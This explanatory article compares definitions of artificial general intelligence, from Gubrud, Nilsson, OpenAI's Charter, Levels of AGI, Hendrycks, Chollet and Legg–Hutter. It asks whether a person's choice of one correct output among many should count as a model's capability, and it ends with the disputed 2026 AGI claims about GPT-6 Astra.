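# Definitions of artificial general intelligence, and whether outputs chosen by people count as a system's own capability

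## What is artificial general intelligence, and what is output selection?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, broadly, a machine with a wide range of abilities at human level or above. The term distinguishes such a machine from programs that do one kind of job, such as playing chess or recognising speech. Researchers, companies and governments use the term but disagree on exactly what a machine would have to do to qualify.

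In output selection, a person chooses which of a system's outputs to keep, show or build on. This matters for AGI because much of the evidence about what AI systems can do reaches the public as single results, such as a proof, a program or a solved puzzle. Chat systems usually answer the same question differently each time, so whoever publishes a result may have seen several others and left them out.

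In a hypothetical case, a user asks a chat system to prove a mathematical statement that she believes is true but cannot prove herself. She finds a mistake in the answer, so she sends the same request in a new conversation. She makes 50 requests in all, each in a separate conversation, and gets 49 wrong proofs and one correct one. She recognises the correct proof and publishes it with a note that the system proved the theorem.

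### Where the term came from

The goal of artificial general intelligence is older than the term. When the computer scientist John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955, the phrase referred to machines that could think, learn and reason as people do. Building such machines proved very hard. Mainstream researchers turned from general-purpose systems to problems in particular domains in the 1970s and 1980s, according to Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction last updated in February 2026. Some of this work was very successful. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, but it could only play chess. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, complained in an interview published in 2000 that it had produced only "dumb specialists in small domains", a remark that Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) quote with approval in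 *Artificial general intelligence*.

The earliest use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" reported so far is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. The paper is about war, particularly the danger that fully automated arms production would push rival states to strike first. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that roughly match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do almost any part of industrial or military work that would otherwise require a human mind, from running a mine to planning a battle. He added that such a system need not be modelled on the brain or be conscious, as long as it could take a person's place.

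The people who made the term common did not know of Gubrud's paper. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, tells the story in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, a blog post from August 2011. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad, human-level abilities. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". A few years later, somebody pointed Goertzel to Gubrud's paper.

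Accounts differ on who coined the term. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), co-written by the AI entrepreneur Peter Voss, credits Goertzel, Legg and Voss together, whereas Goertzel credits Legg alone. The date is more certain. By 22 August 2002, Voss (2002) was already using the abbreviation in *Essentials of general intelligence*, a chapter for the book, which still had the "Real AI" title. Goertzel dates the finished book to 2005, Wang to 2006 and bibliographies to 2007.

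Goertzel and Pennachin had two objections to the alternative term "strong AI", which the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil was using for much the same idea. First, the opposite of strong is weak, and it seemed needlessly rude to call a program like Deep Blue weak. Second, philosophers already used "strong AI" for the claim, which they associate with John Searle, that a system that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel and Pennachin also liked that "general intelligence" echoed the "g factor", the common element that many psychologists believe lies behind a person's scores on different mental tests.

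The natural opposite of AGI was now "narrow AI". Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, gives a practical test for it: if the task or its setting changes a little, a person generally has to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system before it works as well as it did. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* argues that the field had stopped building systems that have intelligence and had begun to rely on the programmer's intelligence to reach each particular goal. That argument is about credit for what people contribute before a program runs, and a similar one has since developed about what they contribute after it finishes.

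Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes the new label in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* as an attempt to get back to the original goal. But Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research at the time, told the magazine that the label was "a pejorative" that divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those supposedly wasting their time on limited aims. She added that many of those limited aims, including game-playing, later helped advance machine intelligence. Mitchell says that common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks once it became clear that robots would keep struggling with physical objects, and the term came to mean what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

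There is still no agreed definition of artificial general intelligence. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, present a table of definitions that begins with Gubrud's, but decline to add their own. They warn of an "illusion of consensus", in which people assume they share a goal because they share a word. Goertzel is less troubled by the lack of a definition, and observes that biologists study viruses without a crisp definition of life. The comparison works better for research than for announcements. A biologist can study a virus for a whole career without deciding whether it is alive, but a person who declares that a machine is an AGI has used some criterion and can fairly be asked what it is.

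Finding evidence of AGI is a separate problem from defining it. Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a survey of the field, thought it might be relatively simple to test for a finished human-level AGI, for example with a robot that could graduate from a university. He found that measures of partial progress were much more controversial. Without an accepted measure, people point to examples. Wang observes that when people say a system has a capability, they often mean that it has shown the capability once, not that it succeeds in most cases. The user with 50 proofs has one such example. Understanding why the same request also gave her 49 failures requires knowing how the system produces its outputs.

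### How a language model produces an output

Most of the systems in dispute are large language models. A language model is a program that calculates what is likely to come next in a given text. It gains this ability by training on a very large amount of writing. The text a user supplies is called the prompt.

The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt, it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the end of the text. It then repeats the process on the longer text until the model produces a token that marks the end or the output reaches a length limit. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), on jmason.ie, quotes a post by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that calls the step from scores to a chosen token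 "sampling".

A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If s_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that the proof so far ends "Assume that n is", and that at a temperature of 1 the model gives "even" a probability of 0.6, "odd" 0.3 and "prime" 0.1. Two separate runs will pick the same word with probability 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01, or 0.46, so they are more likely than not to part company at this point. If the user lowers the temperature to 0.5, the probabilities become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the runs agree more often.

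A one-word difference between two runs can matter a great deal, because the model calculates each token from the text so far, including the tokens already drawn. For example, one run may produce "assume n is even" and reach a proof within a page, while another produces "assume n is prime" and builds the rest of its argument on a case that does not cover the theorem. A proof may be thousands of tokens long, and runs can diverge at nearly every one.

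At a temperature of zero the software always takes the token with the highest probability, but its outputs for the same prompt can still differ. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the explanation from the Thinking Machines post. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size changes with the load. A different batch size can change the order of the arithmetic, and therefore how the computer rounds the numbers. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost tied tokens has the higher probability. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) gives a figure of 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. Morph sells code-editing models and advertises repeatable output, so the figure is best taken as an illustration.

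Engineers can remove this variation, but doing so slows the model down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that makes runs repeatable with an average slowdown of about 34 per cent, compared with 61.5 per cent for the method that Thinking Machines had reported. The software also accepts a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, so that runs at a higher temperature are repeatable too. If the user published her seed, a reader with the same model and software could check her story by regenerating the proof. She could still choose among outputs, though, by trying 50 seeds and publishing the one that worked.

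### Attempts, harnesses and benchmarks

An attempt is one complete run of a system on one problem. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this a "trial" in a January 2026 engineering post and advises running several trials of each task because outputs vary. The user's 50 requests are 50 separate attempts because she opened a new conversation for each one. If she had stayed in one conversation, the model's input would have included its earlier failures and anything she had typed about them.

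The same post distinguishes the transcript of a trial from its outcome. The transcript is the complete record, including every tool use and intermediate result, while the outcome is the state of things at the end. If a travel agent program finishes with the message that it has booked a flight, that message is in the transcript, but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database contains a reservation. The distinction also applies to proofs. All 50 of the user's attempts may well end with a confident statement that the theorem follows, even though it does not follow in 49 of them.

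A model usually runs inside a harness, which is software that sends it prompts, stores its notes, runs its tools, and in some systems checks its answers or chooses among them before a person sees any. Anthropic's "evaluation harness" is related software that runs whole tests and records the results. People who use an ordinary chat window are also using a harness, though they may not know what it does with their requests.

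A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The score normally covers every task, including those the system failed. The user's published proof is a different kind of evidence, because she decided what would count after seeing the results.

### Prompting, correcting and choosing

Someone who says they "used AI" to prove a theorem might have done any of several things, three of which are worth distinguishing.

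Prompting comes before the attempt. The user's request contained only the statement of the theorem. She could also have suggested induction, included a useful result from a recent paper, or sketched the whole argument with one step missing. A prompt can therefore contain anything from a bare question to most of the answer, and a reader who has the prompt can judge how much of the answer it supplied.

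Correction happens while the work is in progress. Suppose that in the twelfth attempt the user had noticed that the fourth line divides by a quantity that might be zero, told the model, and asked it to continue. Her mathematics would then have been part of the proof. Each correction appears in the transcript, so a reader with the full transcript can see what came from her and what came from the model.

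Choosing happens after the outputs are finished and adds nothing to any of them. The model wrote every line of the published proof. The prompt contained no hints, and the user corrected no errors. If she had asked only once and been lucky, the transcript could have been identical. The only trace of her choosing is in the other 49 transcripts, which she is free to delete. This makes choosing much harder for an outsider to detect than prompting or correcting, even when the user isn't deliberately hiding anything and just sees no reason to mention the failed attempts.

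In practice, people mix the three. The user might like the first half of the twelfth attempt, paste it into a new conversation and ask for the rest, which makes her choice part of the next prompt. She might reword her request after ten failures and later report only the wording that succeeded. Over a project of several weeks, she could make dozens of such choices without keeping count. A colleague who knows the field better, or a program that checks proofs, could also choose for her.

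In the plain version of the story, the user gives the model the same prompt 50 times, corrects nothing, and gets 50 finished proofs, one of which is correct. What must a system be able to do before we should call it general, and does one correct proof in 50 attempts count towards that? And who did the work, if the model wrote every line of all 50 proofs and the user wrote none of the mathematics but knew which proof to publish?

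## What do the main definitions of AGI require?

Most definitions of AGI measure one of five things: paid work, performance against skilled adults, a profile of human mental abilities, the efficiency of learning, or success across every possible environment. A system can meet one definition and fail another even when everyone agrees on what it did.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions by two questions. The first is whether a system must already be able to do a task or only be able to learn it. The second is whether the tasks that count are anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. The group, which includes the computer scientist Yann LeCun, argues that a definition is useful only if engineers could build what it describes, any generality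 it claims is real, and progress towards it can be measured. It thinks most well-known definitions fail at least one of these tests. Neither of the two questions covers how much help a system may have, which is what matters for the user with 50 proofs.

### Economic work

In his 2005 AI Magazine article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in a written conversation. He reasoned that systems with human-level intelligence should be able to perform "the tasks for which humans get paid" (quoted in Goldfeder et al.). Researchers could measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably.

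Nilsson's lecture slides list sample jobs, including meeting planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer, so he had both physical and desk work in mind. He argued for building general-purpose systems that people could teach, much as an employer trains a new recruit, rather than writing a separate program for each job.

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Nilsson's test in one way, because it requires systems to do better work than people rather than just acceptable work.

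The word "most" could refer to the value of the work or the number of jobs. Suppose an economy has 60 manual workers who earn £20,000 each and 40 office workers who earn £40,000 each. Office work makes up 40 per cent of the jobs but 57 per cent of the pay. A system that outperforms every office worker but cannot do manual work would do most of the work by value but less than half by number of jobs.

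Small differences in wording can greatly change forecasts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, compare two questions from a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Framing the same question differently also moved the answers by 10 to 15 years. Language models drafted most of the RAND report, with researchers directing and checking the work, but these figures come from the published survey.

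RAND's own definition is close to OpenAI's, but Sarma and colleagues stress measurable performance on tasks rather than the autonomous pursuit of goals. By contrast, the question Grace and colleagues asked about every task specified "unaided machines", which rules out human help more plainly than OpenAI's wording does.

Goldfeder and colleagues have two objections to the Charter's definition. They say that nobody can assess it, because a tester would have to check the system against a constantly growing set of tasks, and that it is not general, because it covers only work with economic value. (Their table of definitions includes the Charter's wording twice, once wrongly credited to researchers at Google DeepMind, with one objection beside each entry.)

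The problem of assessment is less serious than it sounds. A tester could fix a list of occupations on a certain date, draw a sample, and have employers mark the work without knowing who or what did it. The date matters because once software does a job for pennies, that job stops being a large part of economically valuable work. Without a fixed date, a system could keep falling short because of its own success. The objection about generality has some force, although someone is paid to do almost everything that other people do for nothing, including cooking and caring for relatives.

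OpenAI's definition requires autonomy but does not specify how much. Human employees are not fully autonomous either, since receptionists have managers and programmers review one another's code. A sensible reading is that the system should need no more supervision than a person in the same job. The system with 50 proofs falls short on that reading, because few employers would accept a mathematician who handed in 50 proofs, 49 of them wrong, and left someone else to find the correct one. Nilsson's version explicitly allows teaching before the job starts, which for a language model would cover its training and perhaps a good deal of prompting.

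### The AGI clause in the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". For several years, under their contract, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

Such a contract needs a more definite test than the Charter offers. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to these documents, an unpublished 2023 agreement treated AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

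Profit is a poor measure of intelligence, although accountants can check it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) points out that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can generate billions in value. A profit test also doesn't account for human help. A customer who asks a chat system for ten drafts and uses one pays the same subscription as a customer who gets a good draft the first time.

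Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. The companies then signed a new agreement under which an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI, according to a statement they both published (OpenAI, 2025; Microsoft, 2025).

OpenAI would still share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft also had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI, and developers could reach OpenAI's models only through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Microsoft's licence to use the models and products, however, now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI. The announcement contained no definition for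 the panel to apply. In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition had not changed, but did not say what it was.

OpenAI and Microsoft replaced these terms on 27 April 2026. In identical statements, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) said that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft would keep its licence through 2032, but not exclusively. Mint's *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion* takes its figure for the cap from The Information, and Reuters could not verify it.

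Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both conclude that the AGI clause no longer applies. This is a fair inference for the payments and the licence, because both now run to fixed dates. But the April statements do not mention AGI, the expert panel or the research methods, so it is unclear what happened to the rights that depended on them.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published one day before the new deal, repeats OpenAI's mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity but does not define AGI. The Charter's definition still stands, but the revenue payments no longer depend on anyone judging whether a system meets it.

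### Performance compared with skilled adults

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives a graded definition. It rates a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it does that well. The performance scale has six levels.

| Level | Name | Performance |
|---|---|---|
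| 0 | No AI | – |
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4 | Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than all humans |

The percentiles compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, for example, these are adults who are literate and fluent in English. A system is a "Competent AGI" if it reaches the Competent level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, and it may perform much better on some. Physical tasks do not count. In 2023 the team rated ChatGPT and its rivals as "Emerging AGI".

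Goldfeder and colleagues argue that no system with finite resources could perform at a high level on everything. They rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning method works best on every possible problem. But Morris and colleagues' definition covers the cognitive tasks that people do, which are a tiny part of all possible problems. Even so, their Competent level is more demanding than "50th percentile" suggests. Nobody is as good as a typical translator, accountant and chemist all at once, so a Competent AGI would be broader than any person.

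Morris and colleagues proposed a "living benchmark" to which researchers would keep adding tasks, but they did not draw up a list. Until people agree on its contents, two testers with different lists could put the same system at different levels.

One of the team's principles is to judge a system by its capabilities, not its processes. The system does not have to think like a human, understand what it is doing or be conscious. This principle is about what goes on inside a system, so it does not settle whether the user who recognised the right proof is part of that system. A defender of the published proof might still cite it to argue that the system produced a correct proof and that how it did so is irrelevant.

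Morris and colleagues recognise that results can depend on the user. They suggest that DALL-E 2, an image generator, might be at the Expert level in theory but only Competent in practice, because many people cannot write the prompts that produce its best images. If so, a rating describes how a system performs for a certain kind of user, and a tester should say which kind.

"Levels of AGI" rates autonomy on a separate scale from capability. When AI serves as a tool, a person controls the task and hands over routine parts. A consultant does substantial work, but only when a person asks for it. A collaborator works with the person as an equal, and an expert leads the work while the person gives guidance or does some subtasks. An agent, the highest level, works fully autonomously. Greater capability makes the higher levels of autonomy possible, but people can still choose to use a very capable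 system as a tool.

The system with 50 proofs is closest to a consultant. It writes whole proofs, but only when the user asks, and she decides what to do with them. The framework still allows such a system a high performance rating, but the tester must decide which outputs to mark. Suppose a typical mathematician can prove 30 out of 100 such statements, while the system proves 2 of them at the first attempt. Judged on first attempts, the system is well below the median. If an expert picks the best of 50 attempts at each statement, the system might score above the median.

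### A human cognitive profile

Hendrycks and colleagues supply the missing list by taking one from psychology. They define AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its mental skills. To make this measurable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. Psychologists derived these divisions using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which test results tend to rise and fall together across many people.

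The framework has ten domains, each worth 10 per cent of a total "AGI score". A score of 100 per cent means AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues gave these scores to two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history and culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6% | 10% |
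| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information for the task in hand | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4% | 4% |
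| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Working with speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

OpenAI has released newer models since, so the figures are a better guide to how the measure works than to what the best systems can do now. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would be very strange in a healthy adult.

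An ordinary average can hide such a gap. If a system scores 90 per cent in nine domains and zero in the tenth, its average is (9 × 90 + 0) / 10, or 81 per cent, yet it may be unable to remember anything from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system with a total of 90 per cent and nothing for memory storage, which means full marks everywhere else, and say it has a form of "amnesia". They advise testers to publish the whole profile along with the total.

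Another response is to use a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the total zero. The system with nine scores of 90 per cent would then score zero, which fits the idea that a general intelligence cannot completely lack a basic ability. However, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would also both score zero, so the measure would not show the progress between them. The geometric mean is also very sensitive near zero. If the system with nine scores of 90 per cent improved from 0 to 1 per cent in its weakest domain, its total would jump from 0 to about 57 per cent. As a compromise, Fares Fourati proposes a score in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) that combines a range of averages, some of which penalise weak domains much more than others.

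Goldfeder and colleagues raise the more basic objection that human beings are not general. They argue that people are good at what mattered for their survival and cannot see which abilities they lack. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but writing a program that plays much better is not particularly hard. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that brains are general in the way computers are, because with enough time, memory and data they could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

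This dispute is mostly about the word "general". A tester can compare a machine with a well-educated adult without first proving that the adult's intelligence is general. The stronger part of the objection is that a definition modelled on people does not count useful things that people cannot do.

Hendrycks and colleagues take a strict view of engineering that uses one strength of a system to cover up a weakness in another, which they call "capability contortions." Examples are a search tool for a model that cannot recall facts reliably, and a very long prompt for a model that cannot remember last week's work. By the same reasoning, a user who discards 49 wrong proofs is covering up a weakness in the model. The framework does count accuracy to some extent. Four of the ten percentage points for memory retrieval depend on whether a model avoids making things up, and neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5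 earned any of those four.

The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues does not mention autonomy. They cover independence in separate concepts, such as "Recursive AI", which can carry out all of AI research and development without human input. An AGI in their sense might still need a person to give it every task. People also do the grading by hand, and the team expects different graders to give different scores. A lenient grader, for example, might accept the best of several answers instead of marking only the first.

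### Learning efficiency

All the measures so far are based on what a system can do. François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of priors, experience and generalisation difficulty.

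Priors are what a system knows before it starts on a task. Experience is the practice it gets at the task. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond anything the practice has prepared it for. Chollet's full formula averages over many tasks and possible courses of training, but its core is a ratio:

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game. If one needs 10 hours of practice and the other needs 10,000, the faster learner is more intelligent. A system that already knew the game would score low however well it played, because it had little left to learn.

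Nobody can calculate the ratio exactly, because Chollet defines its terms by the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs. He therefore designed a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a rule turns one grid into the other, and the test-taker has to apply the rule to a new grid. In the original version, people and machines had three tries at each new grid, which limited how much they could gain by repeated guessing.

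The ARC Prize Foundation, which develops the ARC-AGI tests, now describes AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition specifies humans as the comparison group, which Chollet's formula does not. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) explains that in the latest test, ARC-AGI-3, a system has to explore an unfamiliar environment, work out the goal and plan its actions without instructions in words. The foundation also measures efficiency directly by comparing how many actions the system and human players take.

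A system that learns puzzles quickly may not learn a profession quickly. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the ARC Prize foundation's organisers say that even a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, because closed, predictable puzzles do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. The test is therefore more useful for showing that a system has not reached AGI than for showing that it has.

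Goldfeder and colleagues also see a contradiction in Chollet's view, since he concedes that human cognition is general only in a limited sense. This doesn't seem like a serious fault, because his definition asks for the scope of tasks to be stated. Their own alternative to AGI, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", is closely related to his definition. It can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can fill gaps where humans are incapable, and they would measure it by how fast it adapts. People could disagree about what is "important", just as they disagree about which work is economically valuable.

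Chollet's definition lowers a system's score for help that people give it in advance. Knowledge that a programmer builds in counts as a prior, and training data counts as experience. This addresses the complaint in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* about systems that rely on their programmers' intelligence.

Choosing among finished outputs is harder to fit into Chollet's definition. The user's 50 attempts were separate, so the model learned nothing from the failures, and the attempts were not practice in Chollet's sense. The model did not gain her knowledge of what a correct proof looks like either. The ratio has no term for the user's contribution if a tester treats the model alone as the system. Treating the model and the user together as the system adds her years of mathematical education to its priors and lowers its efficiency.

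### Success across all environments

Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter removed humans from the definition altogether. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Their formula is

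Υ(π) = Σ_{μ∈E} 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, defined as the rule that chooses its next action from everything it has observed so far. Each μ is an environment, a program that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward is at most 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. Υ(π), the agent's universal intelligence, is a weighted sum of these expected rewards over every environment in E.

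The weights depend on K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment on a fixed reference computer. If that program is 10 bits long, the environment has a weight of 2^(−10), or 1/1,024. If it is 20 bits long, the weight is 1/1,048,576, so success in the simpler environment counts 1,024 times as much. Legg and Hutter built in this preference for simplicity as a form of Occam's razor, the principle that simple explanations deserve more weight than complicated ones.

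Nobody can compute the result, partly because the sum has infinitely many terms but mainly because K cannot be computed in general. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for an environment, a tester would have to run every shorter program to check whether it produces the same environment. Some of these programs never stop, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones, so the tester might wait forever. The weights also depend on the reference computer, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another.

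In a passage quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues, Legg and Hutter acknowledged "various practical challenges" in turning their definition into a usable test. Researchers can approximate the score by running an agent in a random sample of simple environments, as Legg and Joel Veness tried in 2011. The result still depends on the reference computer and the sample.

Legg and Hutter's formula gives better agents higher scores, and an agent doesn't have to do well in every computable environment to get a score. Goldfeder and colleagues regard the definition as impossible to satisfy because no agent with finite resources could do well in all of them, but the formula doesn't require this. The no-free-lunch theorem is also a weaker objection than it seems, because it weights all problems equally, while Legg and Hutter give far more weight to simple environments. A fairer criticism is that the formula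 can't be used to decide when to call something an AGI, because it sets no threshold and doesn't compare the agent with anyone.

The formula contains only an agent and an environment, so a tester has to count any human helper as part of one or the other. If the user answers questions that the model chose to ask, she can reasonably count as part of the environment, and the model gets credit for using her answers well. If she instead chooses among 50 finished proofs, her choice determines which proof is submitted, so it is part of the rule π by which the agent acts, and the score belongs to the model and the user together.

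### How the definitions compare

OpenAI's Charter has the only definition in the table that requires autonomy. None of the definitions specifies how many attempts a system may have or who may choose among them. Under most of them, a tester could therefore reach different conclusions depending on whether they judge the user's single correct proof or all 50 attempts.

| Definition | What it counts | Comparison group | Autonomy |
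|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | Share of paid jobs a machine can do acceptably | People who do those jobs | Unmentioned; teaching allowed |
| OpenAI Charter | Most economically valuable work | Humans, whom the system must outperform | Required; no amount given |
| Reported Microsoft–OpenAI contract test | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | None | Unmentioned |
| Morris and colleagues, *Levels of AGI* | Performance across most cognitive tasks | Skilled adults, by percentile | Optional; rated on a separate scale |
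| Hendrycks and colleagues | Scores in ten cognitive domains | A well-educated adult | Unmentioned; treated under separate concepts |
| Chollet and ARC Prize | Efficiency in acquiring new skills | Human learners, in ARC Prize's version | Unmentioned; built-in knowledge lowers the score |
| Legg and Hutter | Expected reward across all computable environments | None | Unmentioned; any helper belongs to the agent or the environment |

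## Why did one model get opposite verdicts in 2026?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was better than earlier models at operating a computer and finishing long tasks by itself. Within days, some people announced that AGI had arrived and others denied it, based on largely the same test results. They disagreed about a few facts, but most of the dispute arose because they used different definitions of AGI or didn't define it at all.

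### Who said that AGI had arrived?

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed the launch briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

It is hard to tell which definition Brockman meant. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) says he used the one in OpenAI's Charter, but misquotes it as "systems generally smarter than humans". AGI Society says he specified no definition, test or threshold. His other remarks fit AGI Society's account better. The technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes a report from the briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

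Business Standard points out that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. Brockman had also explained why an agreed announcement was unlikely. He said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that OpenAI's founders had once expected a single moment that everybody would recognise as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

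Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been distancing himself from the term AGI for a year. In August 2025 he told CNBC that it was "not a super useful term", according to the newsletter Tech Trenches. Shortly before the launch he gave a podcast interview, Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes him calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on that podcast.

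He still used the term, though. According to Axios (2026), he told customers at a preview that a model inventing things that matter would be "a very AGI-like thing". Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) reports that he told TIME in August he expected OpenAI to declare AGI internally by December. It can be reasonable to use a word you consider badly defined, but a forecast with a date needs a test for whether it has come true.

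The plainest claim came from Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips OpenAI used to train Astra. On 6 September he wrote on X, "AGI has arrived," without defining the term. He had made a similar claim in March, using a definition from the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fortune (2026) reported that Fridman asked when an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang thought AI could already do so, and noted that Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable.

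Fridman's test requires only one success. A single company that briefly reached $1 billion would be enough, no matter how many others had failed. In the same way, the user's one correct proof would pass a test that ignored the other 49.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, according to Fortune (2026). Huang clearly did, since Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and his post also promoted the next 400,000 chips. As The Next Web points out, the incentive does not make the claim false. But it is a good reason to ask for evidence, and Huang's post offered little beyond the size of the training run.

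### Who disagreed, and on what grounds?

Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in the research firm Forrester's post *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. According to the Mexican business magazine Expansión, Marcus also argued on his blog that declaring AGI without defining it muddies the debate, and that Astra falls short of conventional definitions because progress in areas such as programming does not show general ability.

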